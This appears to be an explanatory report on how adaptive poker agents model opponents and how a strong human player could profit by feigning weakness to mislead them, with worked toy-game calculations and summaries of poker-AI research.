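# Can a strong poker player mislead an adaptive agent by feigning weakness?

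## Equilibrium play, adaptation and the risk of being misled

Computers have played poker better than the best humans since the late 2010s. The programs that achieved this mostly worked out one strong strategy in advance and played it against everybody. An adaptive agent instead changes its strategy during a match in response to how its opponent has played. It keeps an opponent model, which is a running estimate of how the opponent plays, and uses it to predict what the opponent will do next. For example, it starts to bluff more against someone who folds too often, and it stops calling big bets with hands that are probably beaten against someone who never bluffs.

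All the evidence in the model comes from the opponent, who can supply misleading evidence on purpose. A strong player can act out a weakness for a while, which is called a feint, and let the agent adjust to it. The switch is the moment when the player drops the feint and starts to exploit the adjustment.

### One hand of poker

In heads-up (two-player) poker, both players put a small forced stake into the pot, receive cards that the other cannot see, and take turns acting. When one player bets, the other can call (match the bet), raise, or fold (give up the pot). Texas hold'em, the most popular form, has four rounds of betting, with shared cards dealt face up between rounds. If nobody folds, the hand ends in a showdown, where both players reveal their cards and the better hand wins the pot. If a player folds, the cards stay hidden, so a player with terrible cards can still win by bluffing,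 which means betting enough to make the other fold.

### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

Heads-up poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. Every such game has an equilibrium strategy, usually one that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. It guarantees its user at least the game value against any opponent, where the game value is the average result per hand when both sides play equilibrium strategies. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the six-player poker program Pluribus, point out that if the players alternate seats, neither has a built-in advantage, and an equilibrium player cannot lose on average no matter what the opponent does. This guarantee does not extend to games with three or more players, so the risk of straying from equilibrium is clearest in the two-player game.

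Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the guarantee and its limits. If a win scores +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the game value is 0, and the equilibrium strategy is to throw each option a third of the time. Against an opponent who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium player still averages exactly 0. A player who always throws paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. Always throwing paper is the best response, meaning the strategy that earns the most against this particular opponent.

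It is also a terrible strategy against anyone else. An opponent who sees what is going on throws scissors and wins every round. Exploitability measures this danger: it is how much more than its game value a perfect opponent could win per hand (or round) against a given strategy. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, write it as the game value minus what the strategy earns against its own best response:

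exp(σ) = u(σ\*, σ\*) − u(σ, BR(σ))

Here σ is the strategy, σ\* is equilibrium play, u is the average payoff and BR(σ) is the best response to σ. An equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. Always playing paper has an exploitability of 1, the worst possible in this game. A milder adjustment, playing paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25 and earns an average of 0.0625 a round against the opponent who favours rock. Both figures are a quarter of those for always playing paper.

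In *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried and Sun (2016) imagine a rock-paper-scissors opponent who has thrown rock in each of the first thousand rounds. A player would then have good reason to throw paper more often. But Brown and Sandholm observe that, except with certain restricted methods, this adjustment makes the player exploitable, because the opponent can change strategy at any moment.

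The forum post *Rock paper scissors is not solved in practice* describes how its author lost a round by relying on a model that was fine for people in general but wrong about his opponent. He had seen a chart showing that people open with rock more than a third of the time, so he challenged a friend and threw paper. The friend had seen the same chart and threw scissors.

### A poker game small enough to solve

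An equilibrium player never profits from an opponent's mistakes in rock-paper-scissors, but does profit from some mistakes in poker. Readers can check which ones in a toy game from Ganzfried and Sun.

Each player has put $1 in the pot. Player 1 holds a king or a jack with equal probability, and player 2 always holds a queen. Player 1 must bet either $10 or $1, and player 2 then calls or folds. If player 2 folds, player 1 makes a profit of $1. After a call, the higher card wins the pot and the bet, so the winner makes $11 on a $10 bet and $2 on a $1 bet.

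Ganzfried and Sun use the game to study how to learn an opponent's habits. In equilibrium, player 1 bets big with every king and with five jacks out of six, and bets small with the remaining jack. A big bet then comes from a king 6 times in 11. If player 2 calls it, the average result is (5 × 11 − 6 × 11)/11 = −$1, the same as folding, so player 2 has no reason to prefer either. Player 2 calls a quarter of the big bets and all of the small ones. Bluffing with a jack then loses an average of $2 (¾ × 1 − ¼ × 11 = −2), the same as betting it small and losing. The game is worth $0.75 a hand to player 1.

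The table gives player 1's average winnings per hand, in dollars, for four ways of betting against three ways of responding.

| Player 1's betting | Player 2 at equilibrium | Player 2 folds to every big bet, calls small ones | Player 2 calls everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Never bluffs (king big, jack small) | 0.75 | −0.50 | 4.50 |
| Always bets big | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
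| Backwards (king small, jack big) | 0.00 | 1.50 | −4.50 |

The column for equilibrium play by player 2 shows that player 2 gains when player 1 bets kings small, because a king then earns player 1 only $2 instead of the $3.50 it should. But player 2 gains nothing when player 1 makes the glaring mistake of never bluffing, or of bluffing with every jack.

An adaptive agent in player 2's seat would switch to the best response, folding to every big bet, once its model showed that player 1 never bluffs. Player 2 would then go from losing $0.75 a hand to winning $0.50. Equilibrium play gives up this $1.25 a hand, which is why people keep building agents that adapt. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, call equilibrium play overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that uses a neural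 network to read the history of many past hands and exploit weak play. *StratFormer* (2026) trains its agent first to predict opponents while playing equilibrium, and only then to exploit them.

There is a respectable case for not adapting to opponents at all. Brown and Sandholm wrote in 2019 that existing exploitation techniques needed to observe too many hands to match human ability outside small games. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that ignores its opponents' tendencies, so a player gains nothing by feigning weakness against it. The risk of being misled arises only for agents that adapt to win more than a fixed strategy would.

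### Taught, then exploited

The same table shows how much an agent risks by adapting. An agent that folds to every big bet holds player 1 to −$0.50 a hand if player 1 really never bluffs. If player 1 starts betting small with kings and big with jacks, the agent loses $1.50 a hand, twice the game value. Its exploitability is $0.75 a hand, compared with $3.75 for an agent that has learned to call everything.

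An opponent can cause this on purpose by teaching the agent a false lesson and then profiting once the agent has learned it. Ge and colleagues call this the "being taught and exploited" problem and credit it to Sandholm's *Perspectives on multiagent learning* (2007), an article on what research into learning among several agents should aim for.

In Ganzfried and Sun's poker example, the opponent starts out extremely conservative and turns aggressive when he suspects that the agent has begun to exploit his caution. They add that he need not have planned this. A run of poor cards can make an ordinary player look timid, and once he notices that image, he will naturally start using it. The two cases look the same to the agent, so a defence against deliberate deceivers also has to work against players who came to look timid by chance.

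McCracken and Bowling, in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, warned that many agents that model their opponents could do arbitrarily poorly against an opponent they cannot model successfully. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) identifies the same weakness in agents that learn their opponent models from data, since nothing but the model limits how much such an agent can lose.

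Human professionals face this problem too. In Scientific American's *Professional Poker Players Know the Optimal Strategy but Don’t Always Use It*, the former professional Igor Kurganov explains that a player who adjusts to an opponent's mistake will "by that, become exploitable yourself". His remedy is to adjust less against people who seem at least as good as he is. That is sensible advice, but it relies on telling strong players from weak ones, and a strong player who feigns weakness is trying to prevent that.

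Outwitting an adaptive program is not easy, even in a very simple game. In *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, adults played 300 rounds against one of eight bots, each of which exploited a different regularity in people's sequences of throws. Participants could recognise and even counter-exploit a bot that used a simple regularity, but not one that tracked more complex patterns. They were trying to escape their own habits and had not planted false ones, so the experiment is limited evidence about skilled deceivers. It does suggest that a deceiver needs a fair idea of what the agent tracks.

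### Why a bluff is not a feint

Bluffing is one form of deception that is already part of equilibrium play. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944, for a simplified poker game, that an optimal strategy must include bluffs. Brown explains in Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that if a program bets only its good hands, its opponents will know to fold.

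*On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) treats randomisation, including bluffing, as unpredictability rather than deception. In the paper, a non-deceptive player follows a fixed mixed strategy that the opponent knows. A deceptive player behaves one way to shape the opponent's expectations over many rounds, then does something else. The paper's example is a pool shark, who plays badly until somebody agrees to play for money, and then plays well.

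A bluff hides the player's card, and it works even if the opponent knows the player's strategy. In the toy game, player 1 can tell player 2, "I bet big with every king and with five jacks out of six", and still earn $0.75 a hand, because player 2, holding the queen, still does not know which card player 1 has. A feint misrepresents the strategy itself. It can fool only an opponent who learns from past hands, and it fails if the player announces, "I will not bluff for the next hundred hands, and then I will".

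### What it would take to succeed

Feigning weakness is worthwhile only if the deceiver finishes the whole match further ahead, on average, than he would have by playing strongly throughout. Winning a large pot after switching to strong play does not show this, because the result must also include what he gave up while feigning weakness.

A pool shark misses shots before any money is bet, but a poker player who feigns weakness is playing for money from the first hand. Suppose each hand of feigned weakness costs the player c dollars compared with honest play, and each hand after the player stops feigning gains g dollars until the agent corrects itself. With n costly hands followed by m profitable ones, the player comes out ahead only if m × g is greater than n × c.

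In the toy game, suppose player 1 pretends never to bluff. This costs nothing while player 2 still plays equilibrium, since player 1 earns $0.75 either way. Once player 2 adjusts by folding to big bets, each further hand of pretending costs player 1 $1.25. Each hand after player 1 drops the pretence gains at most $0.75, so it takes nearly two of them to recover the loss from one hand of pretending. Pretending to bluff with everything works much better. It costs $0.75 a hand once player 2 starts calling every bet, but each hand after player 1 switches to never bluffing gains $3.75, enough to cover five hands of pretending.

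The deceiver also has to infer from the agent's play whether the agent has adjusted. At equilibrium, player 2 folds to three big bets in four, so an agent that has not adjusted will fold five times in a row about 24% of the time, but will call three times in a row less than 2% of the time. A player feigning recklessness can therefore tell fairly soon that the deception has worked, while a player feigning timidity may keep paying for the deception for a long while without knowing. Once the deceiver switches to exploiting the agent, an agent that calls everything sees every card at showdown, along with small bets that had never appeared before, so it should notice the change quickly.

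Feigned weakness should be judged against what the strong player could earn without it. Equilibrium play guarantees the game value, so a deceiver who ends up below it has failed. But many agents have real flaws, and a strong player can often earn more than the game value by exploiting them directly. Ahmadi and colleagues compare the deceiver with the best fixed strategy announced in advance, and call whatever the best sequence of actions earns beyond that the deception bonus. In a real match the standard can be higher still, because an expert who isn't feigning weakness can exploit the agent's mistakes from the first hand.

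## How an adaptive agent builds its model of an opponent

A feint works only if it changes what the agent records, and poker programs record very different things. Some count the opponent's actions, while others don't describe the opponent and only track which of their own strategies has been winning. A player who knows how to fool one kind of program may waste money trying to fool another.

### Counting actions

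The simplest opponent model is a set of counters, one for each action the opponent can take. The agent starts every counter at a small positive number, as if it had already watched a few rounds, and adds one to the matching counter each time the opponent acts. Its estimate of the probability of action a is

p(a) = (α(a) + n(a)) / (A + N)

Here α(a) is the starting count for action a, n(a) is how many times the opponent has taken it, A is the sum of the starting counts, and N is the number of actions seen. Statisticians call the starting counts a Dirichlet prior.

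Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors starts a counter for each move at 1, and the opponent then throws rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. The counters are now 7, 3 and 3, so the agent estimates the chance of rock at 7/13, or 54%. One more rock raises it to 8/14, or 57%. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the agent gets the same expected payoff by responding to this one average strategy as by keeping track of every strategy the opponent might have.

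Ganzfried (2025) points out in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* that the estimate approaches the truth if the opponent's strategy never changes. But the counters give the first round as much weight as the latest. If an opponent throws rock 100 times and then only scissors, the agent keeps throwing paper for about 50 rounds after the switch and loses all of them. The opponent still loses more rounds than he wins, because setting this up lost him about 100. In poker, a deceiver can lose little while pretending and win a lot afterwards, so the same delay can be worth far more to him.

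### Cards that stay hidden

Counters are hard to update in poker because the opponent's cards stay hidden when a hand ends in a fold. In Ganzfried and Sun's toy game, if player 1 bets and the agent, playing as player 2, folds, the agent cannot tell whether to add one to the king's counter or the jack's.

Hands that reach a showdown are a biased sample of an opponent's play. Suppose both players start at equilibrium and player 1 receives 24 jacks. He bets big with 20 of them, and the agent calls a quarter of those bets, so it sees 5 jacks. He bets small with the other 4, and the agent calls every time and sees them all. If the agent counts only the nine jacks it has seen, five of which came with a big bet, it will estimate that player 1 bluffs with 56% of his jacks, when the true figure is 83%.

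Calling a big bet is profitable only if player 1 bluffs with more than five out of six jacks. The agent estimates that player 1 bluffs less often than that, so it starts folding to every big bet. It then sees only the jacks that player 1 doesn't bet big, and each one lowers its estimate of how often player 1 bluffs. This makes the agent exploitable, even though player 1 was playing perfectly and wasn't trying to deceive it.

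In *Bayes' Bluff* (2005), Finnegan Southey and colleagues replaced counters with a limited number of complete strategies, which their agent draws at random before the match. During play, the agent calculates how probable the observed play would be under each strategy, and it responds to a mixture of the strategies weighted by those probabilities. A hand that ends in a fold still counts as evidence, because some strategies make that betting more likely than others do. According to Ganzfried, the method earns significantly more than equilibrium play against weak opponents.

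He also proves that it can settle on the wrong answer even when the opponent never changes. One of his examples is an opponent who throws rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, facing an agent that has drawn three candidate strategies:

| Candidate | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

An equal mixture of the three candidates would describe the opponent exactly. The agent doesn't arrive at that mixture because the first candidate fits the evidence slightly better than the others, and this advantage compounds over the rounds. If the opponent throws each option equally often, the first candidate has about 65% of the weight after 30 rounds and 99.8% after 300. The best response to that candidate is to throw scissors every time, and any opponent who notices this can win by throwing rock.

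Ganzfried's replacement searches all possible strategies instead of a small sample. When a fold hides the opponent's card, the method adds up the probabilities of every way the hand could have gone, given what the agent saw. The search can't get stuck on a fit that is only locally best, so a standard step-by-step optimiser finds the best fit overall. With enough hands, the estimate reaches the opponent's true strategy, provided that the strategy doesn't change, play visits the relevant situations, and the observations are enough to tell strategies apart. Ganzfried describes this fixed-opponent setting as perhaps the simplest possible, and earlier methods failed even there.

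### Starting from equilibrium

Limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have a fixed size, has about 10^18 game states. No match is long enough to fill counters for more than a tiny fraction of them, so the agent needs a sensible guess about everything it hasn't seen. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, start from the guess that the opponent plays equilibrium. Their program, Deviation-Based Best Response (DBBR), then shifts its estimate towards what it observes:

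estimate = (5 × equilibrium frequency + times observed) / (5 + total observations)

The 5 gives the program's guess the weight of five observations. Suppose an equilibrium strategy would raise half the time in some situation, and the opponent has raised 6 times out of 20. The estimate is then (2.5 + 6)/25, or 34%.

The program must estimate which hands the opponent raises with, as well as how often he raises. DBBR does not use the cards revealed at showdowns. Its main version assumes that an opponent who raises less often than he should has dropped his weakest raising hands and kept the rest.

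DBBR played an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000 hands of each 3,000-hand match, then recomputed its model and its best response every 50 hands. Against Dr. Sahbak, an entrant in the 2008 Annual Computer Poker Competition, it won 1.156 small bets per hand, while the fixed equilibrium program won 0.665. (A small bet is the fixed bet size of the first two betting rounds.) Against Tommybot, another entrant, DBBR won 1.054 and the equilibrium program won 0.552. These are big improvements, but Ganzfried and Sandholm chose these opponents because they had performed worst in the competitions.

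Against two opponents, DBBR's win rate fell for several hundred hands before it rose. In hand 1,006 against one of them, a program that always raises, DBBR reached the last betting round with a very weak hand and raised because its model predicted that the opponent would fold most of its weak hands. DBBR had almost no observations of that situation, which equilibrium play rarely reaches, so its model still relied on the equilibrium guess. The opponent kept raising, and DBBR lost a lot of money. A deceiver could deliberately look for such gaps in the agent's observations.

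The agent's guess about which hands the opponent holds looks even easier to exploit. In the toy game, a player who never bluffs bets big half the time, always with a king. A player who bets small with kings and big with jacks also bets big half the time, so DBBR's method would record the same frequencies for both. It would attribute the big bets to kings in both cases, because players at equilibrium bet big more often with kings than with jacks. It would therefore fold to them, which is right against the first player but loses money against the second. A deceiver could switch between the two styles without changing any of the frequencies, so observing more hands would not help the agent. It would have to look at the cards revealed after a small bet, and Ganzfried and Sandholm list using revealed cards as a possible extension.

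*Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* concedes that strong opponents might be able to exploit its algorithm, DBBR, badly, and suggests turning exploitation on only when the program's win rate is above some threshold. This protects against an opponent who is visibly strong, but much less against a feint, because a player who loses money while pretending to be weak raises the agent's win rate toward the threshold.

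### Sorting players into types

Another way to learn from few hands is to decide what type of player the opponent is and assume that he shares the habits of his type. *Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) describes Patrick, a program that takes this approach and has played people online for real money. Patrick places each opponent on a grid by how many hands he chooses to play and by the ratio of his bets and raises to his calls. The types include the Rock, who is very cautious, and the Calling Station, who calls too much and rarely raises.

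The opponent's type determines the starting range of possible hands that Patrick assigns to him. Patrick then updates this range after each bet, call or check, using a predefined template. It also keeps dozens of statistics on each opponent and looks for specific weaknesses. For instance, if an opponent folds to a second consecutive bet 80% of the time, one module recommends bluffing him regardless of Patrick's cards.

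Most hands end without a showdown, and Patrick uses these only to update the statistics. When it sees the opponent's cards, it checks whether they were in the predicted range. If they weren't, it makes a large change to its range for that player and a tiny one to its range for the whole type. It ignores how much money the hand won or lost because the result of any single hand depends mostly on luck.

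Patrick, a program built by Paterson and Sanders, played 64,267 hands of six-player hold'em against 7,159 opponents in January and February 2023, at stakes of 1¢/2¢. It finished ahead by 3.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger forced bet, here 2¢), or $47.81 in total. Without the site's loyalty refunds, it finished ahead by 3.0 big blinds per 100 hands. Paterson and Sanders reported these results themselves.

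The paper gives a margin of about ±2 big blinds per 100 hands but does not derive it, and it looks too narrow. The reported results for stretches of 10,000 hands varied by as much as 18 big blinds per 100, which suggests a standard error of very roughly 2 to 3 for the whole trial. In that case, luck could account for the profit.

These were the lowest stakes available, where many players are weak, and Paterson and Sanders say the opponents do not represent the more skilled players at higher stakes. The average opponent lost 13.0 big blinds per 100 hands, but most of that was probably the site's fee, which cost Patrick 10.8.

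The trial provides almost no evidence about deception. With at most five opponents in each hand, the average opponent can have shared only about 45 hands with Patrick, too few to make an elaborate feint worthwhile when only a few cents are at stake. A determined deceiver could still earn a reputation for looseness cheaply by playing many hands, because players make that choice before the first shared cards, while the pot is small. The program would then apply its assumptions about loose players to him in larger pots.

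### Choosing among prepared strategies

An agent can also prepare several strategies in advance, try them out, and prefer the ones that win. It then needs no description of its opponent and records only the estimated winnings of each strategy.

Maîtrepierre, Mary and Munos (2008), in *Adaptive play in Texas Hold’em Poker*, gave their program five strategies, each built on a different assumption about the opponent's style. A method called UCB, for upper confidence bounds, picks the strategy with the highest value of

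average winnings + σ × √(2 ln n / m)

where n is the number of hands so far, m is the number played with that strategy, and σ is the standard deviation of its results. The second term is large for strategies that the program has barely tried, so it keeps giving them a chance.

The formula assumes that each strategy's results come from a fixed distribution. Maîtrepierre and colleagues knew that an opponent might adapt, so they added a check that few of these designs have. If the best strategy's average over the last 200 hands drops below the lower end of its expected range, the program discards the older results and recalculates from those 200 hands. A deceiver still has some time to profit, because a 200-hand average moves slowly and the agent's winnings during the feint raise it.

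In ten sessions of 1,000 hands each, the program beat Vexbot, which also adapts to its opponents, by 0.05 small blinds per hand. It beat the near-equilibrium program Sparbot by 0.02. Maîtrepierre and colleagues give no margins of error, and 10,000 hands is a small sample for such slight advantages. An early version, Brennus, came eighth out of 17 in the 2007 computer poker competition.

Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013), in *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, object that UCB's guarantees hold only when no adversary can manipulate the payoffs, an assumption that may be wrong for poker. They chose Exp4, whose guarantee holds even if the opponent changes. It plays a weighted mixture of all the prepared strategies and moves weight towards those with higher estimated winnings. After each hand, the agent also calculates what would have happened if it had held other private cards or folded earlier,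 so one hand improves the estimates for every strategy.

Bard and colleagues built their agent's strategies as responses to programs from the 2010 competition. They limited how much each response could lose to a perfect opponent to about 0.1 big blinds per hand, as measured in a simplified version of the game. Then they replayed the 2011 competition on its benchmark server, with the new agent in place of their original entry, which had come third. A version with four strategies averaged 0.317 big blinds per hand against the field, ahead of the next program's 0.277. A version with a response to nearly every 2010 competitor averaged only 0.290, perhaps because the agent wastes hands trying responses that add little.

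To mislead this kind of agent, a deceiver has to lose to one of its prepared strategies until the agent relies on it, and then exploit that strategy. This requires knowing or discovering what the prepared strategies are. The cap on the agent's losses also limits what the deceiver can win afterwards, so he has to keep his own losses small while feigning weakness. The 2011 field was not trying to do this, so the replay shows how well the agent exploits ordinary programs.

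### Neural networks that read the match history

In the most recent designs, a neural network takes the history of the match as input and learns during training how that evidence should change its model of the opponent, instead of following a rule chosen in advance. The choice of training opponents therefore matters a great deal, because the network learns from them which patterns of past play are worth responding to.

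*StratFormer* (April 2026) gives its network 25 numbers at every decision, 15 of which are running frequencies of the opponent's folds, calls and raises in different situations. The network can look back over about 375 hands. It trained on Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck and two betting rounds, against 50 opponents that played fixed strategies made by distorting equilibrium play in various directions.

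The test used 12 new opponents of the same kinds. On average, the agent won 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals. About two thirds of that gain came from one opponent that raised wildly, and without it the average gain is about 0.04. Against a player who called slightly too often, the agent did 0.171 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium player, apparently because it bluffed someone who rarely folded. None of the 12 opponents was deceptive, and the paper leaves for future work opponents who change strategy during a match.

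*AlphaExploitem* (May 2026) feeds its network every action and revealed card from earlier hands instead of the running frequencies. The agent trained against three groups of opponents: hand-written weak players, strong earlier versions of itself, and a wider mix of its past versions. To find out how much the history contributed, the developers ran the same trained agent with the history blanked out.

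| Game and opponents | With history | History blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The figures are big blinds won per hand. Kuhn poker is an even smaller game than Leduc, with three cards and a single bet. In Leduc, about half of the agent's winnings depended on remembering earlier hands. This is good evidence that the network adapts to its opponent, and a feint would target that adaptation.

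*AlphaExploitem* comes closer than *StratFormer* to including deceptive opponents, but not very close. Some of its test players set traps by playing strong cards passively, but this deception lasts only one hand and follows fixed probabilities. Another alternates 50 hands of wild raising with 50 hands of folding everything, whatever the agent does. The agent also trained against past versions of itself, which could adapt to what they saw, so it has some experience of players who change. The paper reports no separate measure of how it copes with them, and it describes no opponent that feigns a weakness, waits for the agent to respond and then switches strategy.

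### How many hands learning takes

*Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker* (Hoehn, Southey and colleagues, 2005) measured how quickly an agent could learn an opponent's strategy under very favourable conditions. The opponents never changed strategy, and the game was Kuhn poker, where two numbers describe every sensible strategy for the second player: how often he bluffs with a jack and how often he calls with a queen. The agent first played to force as many showdowns as possible, estimated the two numbers from counts, and then switched to its best response.

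One learner needed about 200 hands to come close to the maximum profit against one opponent, and several hundred against others. A second learner, which chose among seven prepared strategies by their results, had not reached that level after 900 hands. Hoehn and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to exploit an opponent fully in a short match of a larger game. Modest profits come sooner, and switching to exploitation after 50 hands worked well for matches of up to 400 hands.

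In one comparison, a starting guess about the opponent worth 2 observations did clearly better than one worth 20, because the real evidence soon outweighed it. A strong guess that was also wrong did worst of all. A weak starting guess is a drawback against a deceiver, though, because the agent learns just as quickly from a short, cheap feint as from honest evidence.

Playing a full best response makes this worse, because a small change in the estimate can completely change the agent's play. Suppose an agent in the toy game starts with counts of five jacks bet big and one bet small, which are the equilibrium proportions. If player 1 then shows a single jack after a small bet, the estimated bluffing rate falls from 5/6 to 5/7. Calling is no longer profitable at that rate, so this one hand makes the agent start folding to every big bet.

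### Past play as a guide to future play

Nearly all of these agents assume that the opponent will keep playing as he has so far. Researchers usually make this assumption knowingly. Hoehn and colleagues, for example, call tracking a changing strategy a hard problem and regard exploiting a fixed one as the natural first step. The assumption is a reasonable starting point, but a deceiver plans to violate it by changing how he plays.

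How much the assumption harms the agent depends on how much history the agent has accumulated. If the counting agent in the toy game has seen 50 jacks bet small, it needs to see 250 jacks bet big before it starts calling again, and it will not see any while it keeps folding to big bets.

Forgetting old hands would speed up the recovery, as the 200-hand reset of Maîtrepierre and colleagues does. But Hoehn and colleagues' learner needed about 200 hands to estimate just two numbers about an opponent whose strategy never changed, in a game with three cards. An agent that forgets that quickly in Texas hold'em will be harder to mislead for long, but it will also learn much less about the honest opponents it was built to exploit.

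## How a strong player plants a false impression and profits from it

To profit from an agent that predicts his future play from his past play, a strong player has to choose a false tendency, show it while losing little money, recognise when the agent has adjusted, switch to play that exploits the adjustment, and stop when the agent's model corrects itself. His profit depends mostly on whether the agent is already adjusting during the feint and on how much the agent can observe afterwards.

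### A game with a single bet

The arithmetic is easy in a game even simpler than the one with kings and jacks. The pot is 1. The human holds an unbeatable hand half the time and a worthless hand the other half. He can bet 1 or check (decline to bet). If he bets, the agent can only call or fold. If he checks, both players show their cards, and he wins the pot only if he has the unbeatable hand.

This is the smallest version of the no-limit clairvoyance game from *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022). In equilibrium, the human bets every unbeatable hand and bluffs with half of the worthless ones, and the agent calls half the time. The game and its equilibrium come from that paper, but the calculations built on them below are this report's own.

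An unbeatable hand earns the human 2 when the agent calls and 1 when it folds, for an average of 1.5. A bluff wins 1 or loses 1 equally often, so it averages 0, the same as checking. The human therefore earns 0.75 per hand. (Ganzfried subtracts the 0.5 that each player put into the pot, which makes it 0.25.)

If the human bluffs with a fraction b of his worthless hands and the agent calls with probability q, the human earns

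½(1 + q) + ½b(1 − 2q)

When q is ½, the second term disappears, and it makes no difference how often he bluffs. The table gives his earnings per hand.

| Human's bluffing | Agent calls half the time | Agent always calls | Agent always folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Half the worthless hands | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Every worthless hand | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the agent calls, it risks 1 to win 2, so calling is profitable if more than a third of the human's bets are bluffs.

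### Case A: the agent watches before it adjusts

*Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker* (Billings, 2006) recommends that a program play an equilibrium strategy by default while it observes an unknown opponent, because nobody can exploit the program during that time. Suppose the agent does this for 100 hands and then plays a best response to the opponent's bets in the hands where it saw the opponent's cards.

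The human bets on every one of those 100 hands, whether his cards are strong or weak. The agent calls about 50 of the bets and finds that 25 were bluffs. Because that share is well above a third, the agent starts calling every bet. The feint has cost the human nothing, because he earned 0.75 per hand throughout.

The human now stops bluffing and earns 1 pot per hand. Over the next 50 hands, the agent sees an unbeatable hand about every second deal, so its record moves from 25 bluffs in 50 bets to 25 in 75. If the agent then returns to equilibrium play, the human has gained 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 pots.

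The gain would be hard to see in a single match, because luck alone gives the human's result over these 150 hands a standard deviation of about 13 pots.

Billings argues that the program can leave its safe strategy with little risk, since it chooses when to do so. But the human has chosen what the program sees before then. Billings also suggests mixing the observations with a larger amount of ordinary default data, to stop the program from overreacting. This doesn't help here if the default data has equilibrium proportions, with bluffs making up a third of bets. The estimate moves less, but a best response depends only on whether the estimate is above or below a third. Suppose the program starts with 60 imaginary bets, 20 of them bluffs. After the feint, its record has 45 bluffs in 110 bets, or 41%, and it still takes 25 bets with unbeatable hands to bring that down to a third.

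A player following the equilibrium strategy would show this agent 37 or 38 bets, about a third of them bluffs, and luck would decide whether the agent then called everything or folded everything. By feinting, the human can choose which of these mistakes the agent makes and prolong it.

### Free feints and costly ones

As with kings and jacks, bluffing too much or too little costs the human nothing until the agent changes its play. But checking with the unbeatable hand costs him money immediately, because the hand earns 1.5 on average if he bets and 1 if he checks.

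Suppose he uses the 100 hands to play backwards, checking every unbeatable hand and bluffing with every worthless one. The agent sees 25 bets, all of them bluffs, and forms a much stronger false impression. Correcting it takes 50 unbeatable hands, or 100 hands of play, so he gains 25 pots after the switch instead of 12.5. But playing backwards cost him 0.25 pots per hand, or 25 pots in total, so he only breaks even. The money he gave away is a gift to the agent, and some defences track such gifts.

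The human can also feign ignorance about bet sizes. Ganzfried shows that when he can bet either 1 or 2, he should never bet 1 in equilibrium. If he makes that mistake, the agent can call anywhere from half to two thirds of the time and still be playing an equilibrium strategy.

If the agent calls half the time, small bluffs cost the human nothing, but each small bet with the unbeatable hand costs him a sixth of a pot. If it calls two thirds of the time, those bets cost him nothing, but each small bluff costs a third of a pot. Ganzfried proposes calling five ninths of the time, on the assumption that the opponent is otherwise as rational as possible. Either kind of small bet then costs the human a ninth of a pot. Ganzfried was looking for a principled way to choose among equilibria, but his choice also prevents the human from using small bets to deceive the agent without losing money on them.

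### Case B: the agent adjusts at once

Suppose instead that the agent starts calling everything almost immediately. The human earns only 0.5 per hand while he bluffs with everything, so each hand of the feint costs him 0.25.

If the strong player feints for D hands, the agent sees D bets, half of them bluffs. The share of bluffs falls to a third once the agent has seen D/2 more bets, all with unbeatable hands, which takes another D hands. The player gains 0.25 on each of those later hands, which only repays the cost of the feint.

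Bluffing less often doesn't help the human. Compared with folding, the agent gains 2 when it calls a bluff and loses 1 when it calls the unbeatable hand. It stops calling when these gains and losses add up to zero, so the human can win back at most what the feint cost him. In Case A, by contrast, the agent folded to half of the bluffs, and the human's winnings from those pots covered his losses on the bluffs it caught.

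The human does worse against an agent that forgets old bets. Suppose the agent remembers only the last 60 bets. A feint of 60 hands costs the human 15 pots. After the switch, the agent corrects itself in about 40 hands, because unbeatable hands replace the old bluffs in its memory. The human wins back 10 pots, which leaves him 5 pots worse off than if he had played honestly.

### Case C: the agent stops looking

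The human can also feign timidity by never bluffing. This also costs the human nothing while the agent plays its equilibrium strategy. Over 100 hands the agent sees about 25 bets, all with the unbeatable hand, and starts folding to every bet. The human then bluffs with every worthless hand and earns 1 per hand.

This time the profit doesn't run out. The human bets every hand and the agent folds every hand, so the agent never sees the human's cards again and its record stays at no bluffs in 25 bets. Billings calls this a "folding trap" in his description of Vexbot, his group's adaptive program, which plays a best response to its current model. If that model showed an opponent bluffing slightly too rarely to make calling worthwhile, Vexbot could stop calling in all close situations and miss the evidence that the model was wrong.

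An agent that adjusts at once is fooled even sooner. The human loses 0.25 per hand until he is sure the agent has started folding, but losing a few pots matters little when the profit lasts the rest of the match. With kings and jacks, the payoffs made feigning recklessness the better choice. Here both feints have the same payoffs, and feigning timidity is better because it stops the agent from learning.

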